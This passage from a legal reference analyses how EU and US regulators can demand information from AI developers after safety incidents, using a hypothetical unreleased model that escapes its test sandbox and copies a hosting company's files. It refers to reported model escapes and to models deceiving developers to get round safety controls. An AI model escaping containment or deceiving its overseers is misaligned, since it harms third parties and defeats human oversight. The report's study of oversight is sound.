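HeidelbergCement, a German building-materials group, won the most important case for companies. The Commission began inspecting cement producers in 2008 and sent several rounds of questions before ordering HeidelbergCement in March 2011 to answer a 94-page questionnaire. The Commission described the suspected infringements as market sharing, price coordination, restrictions on trade and "other related anticompetitive practices" in cement and related products.

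HeidelbergCement asked the courts whether the Commission had sufficiently explained its request for information. The General Court, the lower EU court, ruled that it had. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the whole request. The Commission had asked an extraordinary number of questions about very different kinds of information. Its reasons were so short, vague and generic that neither the company nor a judge could tell whether it needed the answers.

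In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court of the European Union restated the rule that the Commission must clearly indicate what it suspects, but does not have to share its evidence or give a precise legal analysis. Courts also consider how far the investigation has progressed. They may excuse vague reasons at the start, when the Commission knows little. By 2011, the Commission had been investigating cement for over two years and could have been more specific.

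In *Morton Salt*, the US Supreme Court held that an American agency with a suitable statute can request information out of mere curiosity, but the European Commission can't do so under Article 18. HeidelbergCement waited five years for its judgment, though, and by then the Commission had closed the cement investigation, in July 2015, without finding an infringement.

### Heavy work can be proportionate

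The European Commission suspected Qualcomm, an American chip designer, of selling chips for mobile internet devices below cost to drive out Icera, a small British rival. In March 2017, after sending Qualcomm its formal objections and holding a hearing, the Commission ordered the company to answer another long set of questions or face a penalty of €580,000 a day. Qualcomm objected that it would have to compile figures it did not track in its ordinary business, and that the Commission was making it prove its own innocence.

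The General Court dismissed the challenge in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021). The judges accepted that the work was considerable but found it proportionate to the needs of the investigation and the suspected infringement. Qualcomm itself had criticised the Commission's comparison of prices and costs, so officials had good reason to ask for better figures even at that late stage. The Commission asked for facts and data, which *Orkem* allows.

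Short deadlines are easier to challenge. Schwenk Zement, another company in the cement investigation, persuaded the General Court in 2014 that two weeks was too little time to answer one group of questions, although it lost nearly all its other arguments at that stage.

A recent British case suggests that judges may be just as reluctant to intervene in safety cases. In February 2026 the media regulator Ofcom used the Online Safety Act to demand statistics from Meta, TikTok and X on the posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful material. X called it the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, the High Court in London dismissed the companies' challenge on 30 October. The Egyptian site Elbalad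 reports that the judges found the evidence of burden too weak and noted that the companies had not raised the problem with Ofcom when they received the notices. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but a developer that plans to complain about a request should probably first send the AI Office an objection with a cost estimate.

### Search terms and private documents

The Meta litigation concerned a newer kind of request, in which the Commission specifies search terms and the company hands over every document that contains them. In March 2019 the Commission sent Meta, then called Facebook, more than 100 questions about its business. Meta chose its own search terms to find documents for its reply, and its outside lawyers removed documents they considered irrelevant. That November the Commission demanded documents without this relevance review. It reused Meta's search terms for some employees'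 documents and wrote new terms for others, based on Meta's replies and on internal documents that a British parliamentary committee had published.

After months of bargaining, the Commission issued a narrower decision in May 2020. It covered three executives and carried a possible penalty of €8 million a day. The search terms still included common phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over* (2023). Meta argued that such terms would inevitably capture many irrelevant documents, some of them private.

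The General Court ruled against Meta in May 2023. It considered a request necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it made the request, that the information might help establish whether an infringement had taken place. *Competition* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that Meta had challenged some terms as examples and asked the judges to assess the request as a whole. The judges refused because one vague term does not make the others vague. They reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application, found none of them unnecessary, and presumed the rest valid.

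That approach is demanding for the company because each term may look defensible alone even if together they bring in far too much. Meta made the refusal to assess the terms together one of its grounds of appeal. The Commission disputes that the list was enormous. Its lawyer told the Court of Justice that there were hundreds of terms, not thousands, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025).

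Meta had more success on privacy, winning safeguards before the main judgment. In October 2020 the General Court's president suspended part of the request until the Commission set up a protected procedure for documents that were unrelated to Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data. Meta would put these in a virtual data room, where a few investigators could read them with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers could comment before anything went into the case file. If the two sides still disagreed, a director in the Commission's competition department would decide. Meta could remove names, but had to restore them if the investigation required it. The General Court later held that these safeguards made the intrusion on privacy proportionate.

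The data room does not cover mixed documents, such as an email in which an executive discusses both a product and a colleague's illness. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) lists this among Meta's complaints on appeal. On 26 February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it dismiss Meta's appeals. He thought the Commission could take mixed documents without a data room, according to the Court's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). He also wrote that whether a request is necessary can't be judged on purely quantitative criteria. The judges don't have to follow his opinion and do not appear to have ruled yet.

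### Applying the tests to an AI incident

Suppose the AI Office asked a developer, "How many incidents occurred, and how did your risk assessment fail to foresee them?"

The AI Office would first have to say why it wanted the information. A purpose such as "to assess compliance with the AI Act" might be enough for a single question, because the duties involved are clear from the question itself, but it would be a poor explanation for a 94-page request. The AI Office could avoid this problem by naming the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. It also has less excuse for vagueness than it had in August 2026, because it already had answers from its first round when it sent its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

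The AI Office could easily show that the information is necessary. It could use the number of incidents to judge whether the developer reported them all, and the risk assessment to see whether anyone had considered the danger. If the developer objected that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the AI Office could tie the question to the developer's duty to evaluate a model that it later sold.

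The AI Office could also copy the Meta request and demand every internal message containing "escape" or "sandbox". Programmers use "escape" for a way of writing special characters and "sandbox" for any isolated test environment, so the search would produce thousands of irrelevant messages. Under the *Meta* judgment, those irrelevant results alone would not make the search terms unlawful, and the developer would have to challenge each term separately in its application to the court.

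Counting the incidents could take a lot of work, because someone has to read the logs, as Anthropic did to find its breaches. If a developer's models had broken into other companies' systems and the developer had enough time to respond, it would struggle after *Qualcomm* to show that a similar search was disproportionate. A regulator would find it harder to defend an order to repeat the evaluations, because Qualcomm had to process existing data, not run experiments.

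The second half of the question has a more serious defect: by asking how the assessment "failed", the AI Office would assume that it did, and inadequate risk assessment can itself breach the Act. A developer that answered in those terms would come close to admitting a breach, so it could rely on *Orkem* to refuse to answer that half only.

The AI Office could get nearly the same information by asking for the risk assessment itself, the date staff approved it, and every passage about agents leaving a test environment. If there is no such passage, the developer has to say so. *Orkem* fits the AI Act badly here, because failing to assess a risk that the law requires a company to assess is almost the whole infringement, whereas in a cartel case the Commission can establish that two managers met and still have to prove what they agreed. A developer might argue that even the factual question therefore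 demands a confession. That argument would probably fail, because *Orkem* protects companies from having to admit the infringement, not from having to disclose damaging facts. If it succeeded, the AI Office could never ask whether a company had done what the law requires.

The Commission's November questions mostly stayed within that limit. Even the question about what the companies had changed since the incidents did not require them to admit a breach, although a change may suggest that the earlier safeguards were inadequate.

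### What the AI Act leaves open

The competition judgments tie the stated purpose to a suspected infringement. Article 91 requires a stated purpose but no suspicion, so the Commission could argue that it need only name the duty it is checking. A provider could answer that it deserves at least as clear an explanation as in a competition case, because the maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, three times the maximum for a bad answer under Article 18. The Commission's argument fits the text better. But a judge must still be able to tell why each group of questions is necessary, and the reasoning in *HeidelbergCement* would apply to a long and miscellaneous questionnaire even if the Commission suspected nothing.

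A provider may not be able to challenge a request at all. EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, so in competition cases a company can challenge a decision but not a simple request. The AI Office's August letters are called simple requests but are probably binding, so it is unclear whether a court would review them. If a provider sued and the Commission replied that the letter was not binding, the provider might lose the case but gain a good defence against any fine for not answering. A company normally has two months and ten days to sue. That period ended in early November for the August letters and runs until mid-January 2027 for the questions of 6 November.

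Whether a request is labelled simple or binding could also affect a company's protection against forced confessions. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), a steel-tube maker complained about incriminating questions, and the Court of Justice replied that the company had answered a simple request voluntarily. A court might say the same to a developer that treats an AI Office letter as optional and answers everything. Objecting in writing to any question that may be incriminating and answering the rest would be safer.

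In competition cases, legal privilege prevents the Commission from reading a company's correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. The law firm Orrick, in its guide *The EU AI Act*, expects the same protection to apply under the AI Act because privilege rests on fundamental rights. The protection does not cover a company's own lawyers or, on the traditional rule, a firm whose lawyers are qualified only in the United States. If an American developer asks its usual law firm to investigate an escape, as Cruise did after its crash, the Commission could be entitled to the report.

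No court has decided whether a developer can insist on a data room for dangerous technical material, such as a transcript in which a model finds a way into a hospital's network. The *Meta* order protected private life, and a working attack method is not private in that sense. Logs that contain customers' medical or financial details are closer to what the order protected. For other material, a developer would have to argue that supervised reading is enough for the AI Office's purpose and that requiring a copy is therefore disproportionate.

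## Laws that turn requests into standing duties

A regulator that relies on requests has to know what to ask. Some American states have instead passed laws that require frontier developers to report safety incidents without being asked. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed another in 2026. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act.

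### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI laboratories, they must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their models' weights. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

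New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 is close enough to both that the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists all three as laws the bill targets. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A start-up that has spent billions on training but earned only $60 million in three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under California law.

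| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; a further tier above $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
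| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers; continuing assessment for the largest |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million per violation per day |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not passed; its co-author is rewriting it |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In California, stolen weights or a loss of control count as incidents only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls can count without an injury, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition for theft or loss of control. A developer whose model escaped from a test and hurt nobody would often not have to report this to California, but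 would probably have to report it to the Commerce Department, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

SB 53 also protects employees, which no request can do. The FTC's chatbot order demanded documents about concerns that staff had raised but did not protect those staff. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for risk assessment who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. The June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act also had whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors left them out of the July bill.

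### Three rule-makings in 180 days

The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
- the licensing and supervision of "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would assess the largest developers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new disclosures.

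All three would have to go through notice and comment. The Under Secretary could also make rules on the format of reports, what companies may redact, and how state attorneys general opt in.

Trahan's office calls this rule-making power "narrow", and the bill itself specifies who must report, what triggers a report and how fast it must arrive. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

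That restriction fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking advances in efficiency into account. Better training methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower it.

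Under the FRONTIER Act, an incident report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more information, but only by regulation. Developers could therefore comment before new requirements were added, but officials would find it harder to follow up on a report that lacked detail. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would instead have let officials choose most of their questions as they went along. Under the Act, officials could ask for a developer's audit report, with sensitive passages removed, but Trahan's summary mentions no general power to demand documents or testimony. To learn why a developer's containment had failed, officials might still need another statute, such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

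The three regulations would be hard to finish in 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The office would have to hire staff, publish drafts, read comments and issue final rules in that time. The bill provides for fees from developers, but only to cover the cost of the registration system.

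Incident reporting could begin before those rules were issued, because the statute already specifies a basic report. The office would only have to set up a confidential channel, also within 180 days. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, so if the rules came out on time, developers would have about six months to apply them. The Under Secretary would then review the minimum requirements every year and could draw on the incident reports. A regulator could copy this sequence, starting with simple factual reports and adding detailed standards later.

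The bill also goes well beyond requiring information. The verification organizations would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and recommend corrections. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it provisionally for up to 45 days, or for up to 90 days under a renewable final order.

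### The bill after the November elections

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to committee on 23 July. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to amend it in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. The bill was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

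Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On the 19th Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

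Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If a bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The bill Vedomosti describes would give an AI standards centre $100 million a year, which sounds more like the broader June draft than the FRONTIER Act, so Obernolte may have had a larger package in mind. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw bipartisan interest in frontier safety but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

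### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws, and the June draft would have pre-empted state rules for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

The July bill narrowed the clause to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. A state could argue that a law already in force is not new, but a developer would quote the summary from Trahan's office, which named all three state laws as targets.

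The July clause had no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the clause would take effect immediately, while the federal market for outside assessment would take years to develop. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Under the July text, California could have stopped receiving incident reports months before the Commerce Department had a way to receive them.

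Trahan's November version would largely remove the threat. It would set a federal "floor" and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Judges might still have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law that gives developers 15 days to report a long list of incidents covers more incidents than the federal bill but allows more time to report them.

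Industry groups would prefer one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that differing state requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument applies less well to these three laws than to AI law in general, because their heaviest duties fall on very large companies. But even a large developer gains little from filing three differently worded accounts of the same incident. Congress could remove that duplication by letting one report satisfy every authority.

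President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

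None of these steps repeals a state law, and the administration's argument would have that effect only if a judge accepted it. But the pressure can work without a judgment. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

### The free-speech limit on compelled disclosure

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that information. Under the ruling, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement reasonably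 helps prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

If a disclosure falls outside that category, a court may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, addressed the limits of compelled reporting in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The court thought these reports went beyond ordinary commercial disclosure because they made companies express views on politically contested subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and held that X would probably win. California later agreed not to enforce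 the reporting provisions.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and, in effect, act as the state's censors.

The risk assessments in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act differ from those in *NetChoice*, although a developer could compare them because both ask a company to judge the dangers of its own product. The children's law in *NetChoice* was about what people might read or see, while an assessment of whether a model can break into a computer network is about what the model can do. A developer can describe the results of a hacking test without taking a political position. California also lets developers choose their own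 methods, so the published framework is closer to a description of company policy than to an answer on a contested question.

xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The company argued that the law compelled its speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI had not identified a particular secret that the summary would reveal, and had not shown that its speech claim was likely to succeed. The ruling was preliminary, so another developer with more specific evidence could do better.

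### Reports that only a regulator reads

California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The FRONTIER Act would allow access only to officials who need the information, and the Under Secretary would give Congress only anonymised and aggregated accounts of incidents. A developer might seem to have less reason to object if its report stays confidential.

In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment can apply even if a company speaks only to the government, so the confidentiality of the assessments did not by itself defeat the First Amendment challenge. The court relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for confidential lists of charities' major donors.

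If the reports are confidential, the state could lose its argument under *Zauderer*, which rests on the value of information to customers. Customers can't use a report they never see, so the state would have to rely on a different interest, such as public safety.

Still, a confidential report is probably easier to defend in court than a published one. Confidentiality answers most of xAI's trade-secret objection, as long as officials keep the report secure. If a judge asks whether the state could achieve its purpose less intrusively, the state can point out that it has already ruled out publication. Agencies have also long collected business records and reports for their own use, as the FTC did in *Morton Salt*.

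A reporting duty's exposure to legal challenge depends more on what developers must report than on who reads it. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the children's assessments with a purely factual requirement that businesses count and disclose the privacy requests they received. An AI incident report that gives the date, the systems involved and the sequence of events is similarly factual, so it should be fairly safe even if published. A forecast of the chance of a catastrophe is more open to challenge, even if it stays confidential. The FRONTIER Act's deception trigger is a difficult case because a developer must decide whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" before it knows whether it has to report.

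The same distinction should apply to one-off requests. An agency that fears a First Amendment challenge would be safer asking a developer for its existing risk assessment than telling it to write a new one.

### Standing duties or requests

Standing duties treat companies more equally than one-off requests do. Every developer above the threshold has to report the same events, so a company would find it hard to claim that the government had singled it out in retaliation for its opinions. A regulator that sends questionnaires only after scandals learns mostly about companies in trouble. Regular reports also show changes over time, such as whether developers are finding more risk in their internal use of AI from one quarter to the next.

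Legislators also have to defend a reporting law in public. Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, plans to bring it back. Everyone could read the bill and see who opposed it, whereas the Super Intelligence Force held no public consultation before it told the whole industry to report incidents.

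A request is much faster than a standing duty. The AI Office sent its first questions about three weeks after its powers took effect. Congress would first have to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would then give large developers a year to publish a framework. Officials can also tailor a request to one company's problem, while a standing form has to suit every developer. If the first answer raises a new question, officials can send another letter without amending a statute.

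Legislators may also fix a definition before they understand the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Read literally, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the breach.

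## Which questions each regulator could ask about the same incident

In this hypothetical incident, an American developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model leaves its test environment, enters the servers of a web-hosting company with customers in the United States and Germany, and copies some of the customers' files. The developer notices four days later. It sells other models in both countries, and its website says it tests new models in secure isolation.

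A regulator could tell the developer to:

1. provide the complete log of the test run;
2. provide every report on the model's hacking and containment tests that it finished before the incident;
3. state how many times in the past twelve months one of its models entered an outside system without the owner's consent;
4. name the outside organisations that evaluated the model;
5. explain in writing how the model got out;
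6. estimate the chance of another escape in the next twelve months, and the harm it could do;
7. repeat the test under controls that the regulator specifies, and send the results;
8. report every month from now on whether it has happened again.

### How the questions fare under each power

The table below assumes that each regulator can use its power for this incident at all. That assumption is safe for the FTC, because the developer's claim about secure isolation gives the agency a consumer-protection reason to ask, and a court would enforce an investigative demand unless the FTC clearly lacked jurisdiction.

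The assumption is less safe for the other two powers. To use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the government would have to show that the power is still in force and that the answers serve national defence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission would have to connect an unreleased model to one of the Act's duties. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that it does not cover testing. If Regnier is right, the German customers would help the Commission's case.

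In the table, "settled" means that the statute's wording or a ruling on a similar demand clearly covers the question. "Arguable" means that both sides have a serious argument, and "untested" means that neither the wording nor any ruling gives much guidance. No court appears to have ruled on an Article 91 request, so "settled" in that column is based only on the statute's wording.

| Question | Information-only? | FTC study order | FTC investigative demand | Section 705 | Article 91 |
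|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the test run | Yes | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Existing test reports | Yes | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Number of similar events | Yes | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled, if the search is proportionate |
| Names of outside evaluators | Yes | Settled | Settled | Arguable: weaker link to national defence | Settled |
| Explanation of the cause | Yes | Settled for what staff know; arguable if they must investigate | Settled for what staff know, and the FTC can question them in person | Settled for what staff know; arguable if they must investigate | Arguable: no forced admission of a breach |
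| New risk analysis | Borderline | Untested | Untested; poor evidence of a past violation | Untested | Arguable: Article 55 may already require one |
| Repeat of a safety test | No | Untested, doubtful | Untested, doubtful | Untested, doubtful | Not covered; the Commission can test the model itself under Article 92 |
| Monthly reports | Borderline | Arguable: the statute mentions annual reports | Untested, doubtful | Arguable: the statute mentions reports and record-keeping | Untested |

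None of the American requests would need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act if they went to this developer alone. The Super Intelligence Force could ask all eight questions in one letter, but it could compel answers only if the president invoked a statute.

The log and the test reports already exist, so the developer could object to little except the disclosure of secrets. The number of similar events is harder to establish. A developer that has reviewed a tenth of its test runs can truthfully report that it found two escapes in them. If the regulator wants it to search the rest, that may require a review like Anthropic's of 141,000 runs, and the two sides will argue about the burden. Either way, the regulator learns little from the number unless the developer also says how many runs it searched.

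A developer can quickly name its outside evaluators, but that answer may lead to the most further questions. The FTC could send each evaluator a separate demand, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency's current investigation covers METR. An evaluator may also have been running the test when the model escaped. According to Punto Informatico, in October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, listed independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of AI agents.

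The Commission can't send an evaluator an Article 91 request, but knowing the evaluator's name would help it choose independent experts to test a model. Before it appoints an expert, the implementing regulation, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires it to consider whether that expert had a contract with the developer in the previous twelve months. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese media that developers of very capable models have to use outside experts to test them, so the names are also relevant to compliance.

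Regulators need an explanation of the cause because a log may show what a model did without showing whose mistake allowed it. When a Gemini model entered three companies' systems, it guessed login details that it treated as part of the test, according to Google's account in Soares. Unclear instructions could be as much to blame as weak isolation. An American developer can't refuse to explain by claiming the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which doesn't protect companies. In the EU, *Orkem* would let the developer decline to call its safeguards inadequate, but it would still have to describe how the model got out. The developer may not know the cause after four days, so a regulator would do better to demand the log immediately and the explanation a few weeks later.

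Demanding the new risk analysis raises a free-speech problem in the United States because a forecast is an opinion. It would also be an odd demand in an FTC investigation, because the chance of a future escape does not show whether the developer broke the law. The European Commission has the best argument for asking, since EU law already requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks.

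Neither the FTC Act nor section 705 mentions requiring a company to run a test. An American agency would have to argue that running a test is part of preparing a report, and Justice Jackson's remark in *Morton Salt* that a power to demand reports does not extend to demanding automobiles makes that argument difficult. The European Commission can avoid the argument by testing the model itself. The implementing regulation forbids the developer to restrict access in ways that seriously hinder the evaluation, although the developer may object that an expert is not independent.

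Even with this power, the Commission may have to wait. Testing Anthropic's Mythos took months after American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted to AFP (in a report carried by The New Indian Express) that this could happen again. Repeating the test might also explain little about the original escape if the developer has since changed the model or repaired the test environment.

Monthly reports would be easiest to justify under section 705, which mentions reports and record-keeping. The Commerce Department once planned to use it to require quarterly reports. The FTC could more easily obtain monthly reports by proving a violation and writing them into a consent order. Article 91 requires each request to set a deadline, which suggests that a request calls for a single response. Because Article 55 already requires providers to report serious incidents, monthly reports would mainly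 tell the Commission about minor events and confirm when a month had none.

### Where asking becomes requiring

A simple check for an information-only request is whether the developer could satisfy it by truthfully answering "none" or "we don't know". A developer that kept no log of the test run, has no test reports, or doesn't know the cause of the incident complies by saying so. The answer may still embarrass it, and another law may punish it for keeping no records.

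The developer can't answer "none" to an order to repeat a test, because it has to start the model, assign staff and accept the risk of another escape. Such an order requires conduct, even if the regulator receives only a written result. The risk analysis is a borderline case that depends largely on the wording of the request. The developer can answer "none" to "send us any estimate you have made", but not to "make an estimate".

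Most requirements have a similar information-only version. For example, instead of ordering a new test, a regulator could ask for the results of any repeat tests the developer has already run. If the developer has run none, the regulator would learn only that.

Each monthly report passes the check, since "none that we know of" is a complete answer. But monthly reports are borderline because the duty continues after each answer, so the developer has to organise its work around the next report.

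Judges used similar reasoning in the Line of Business litigation, where it helped the FTC that manufacturers could use estimates and did not have to change their accounts. NHTSA's crash order is easier to defend because a company need not report a crash it has not heard of. The NRC's 2012 letter fails the check because nuclear operators without a modern flood calculation were expected to make one. That did not make the letter unlawful, because the NRC could demand safety analyses under each plant's licence. A demand that fails the check needs a clearer legal basis than a general power to ask questions.

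The Super Intelligence Force's demand was more than a question, and Anthropic could not have complied just by writing a letter. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, recalled that officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations its models had affected, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence.

### How the earlier cases compare

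Apart from the Force, every American or EU authority whose demands this reference describes could cite a statute. NHTSA, the NRC and the AI Office used laws written for the industries they supervise, while the FTC and the Commerce Department relied on older, broader laws. An older law can be enough to demand information but leave the agency able to do little about the answer. The FTC might face this problem if it had to prove that the escape in the example injured consumers.

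On paper, the triggers range from none for an FTC study to a defined collision for NHTSA. In practice, regulators have mostly asked about safety after something went wrong. The NRC's letter came after Fukushima, NHTSA's first standing order after air bags ruptured, and the Force's statement after 20 visa applications. The AI Office's August requests also followed the summer's incidents, but their questions were more general. One was whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A regulator could ask this of a developer that has never reported an escape, ideally before one happens.

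The official penalties are a poor guide to what companies risk. Under section 705, the threat of prison matters far more than the fine, and Cruise suffered more from losing its permits than from its penalties. Nobody knows how much of the AI Act's maximum fine the Commission would impose for one bad answer. The Force specified neither a penalty nor a means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

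Refusing openly has usually been safer than misleading a regulator. The manufacturers in the Line of Business case, and Meta in its dispute with the Commission, gained time by going to court, though they lost. No frontier developer appears to have refused a compulsory request about safety, perhaps partly because AI companies can't be sure which requests are optional. The AI Office called its August letters "simple" requests, but Virkkunen had said that requests would "become mandatory" that month, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the August requests as legally binding.

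Confidentiality rules vary more than the power to request information. The NRC and NHTSA publish much of what they receive, while leaking a confidential answer to a section 705 request is a crime. In AI Act proceedings, the Commission gives a company a week to object before publishing material the company considers confidential, slightly less than the FTC's usual notice. Under the implementing regulation, if the Commission asks a company to identify its trade secrets and the company doesn't, the Commission may assume there are none.

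The regulation could also make victims reluctant to share information. In the example, the hosting company does not supply a model, so the Commission can't compel it to answer under Article 91 and would have to ask for its help. If the Commission later accused the developer of an infringement, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the unredacted documents in the file, including the hosting company's. A company that volunteers documents agrees to this access. The advisers are not allowed to pass the documents on, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but a company might still hesitate to describe its own security weaknesses.

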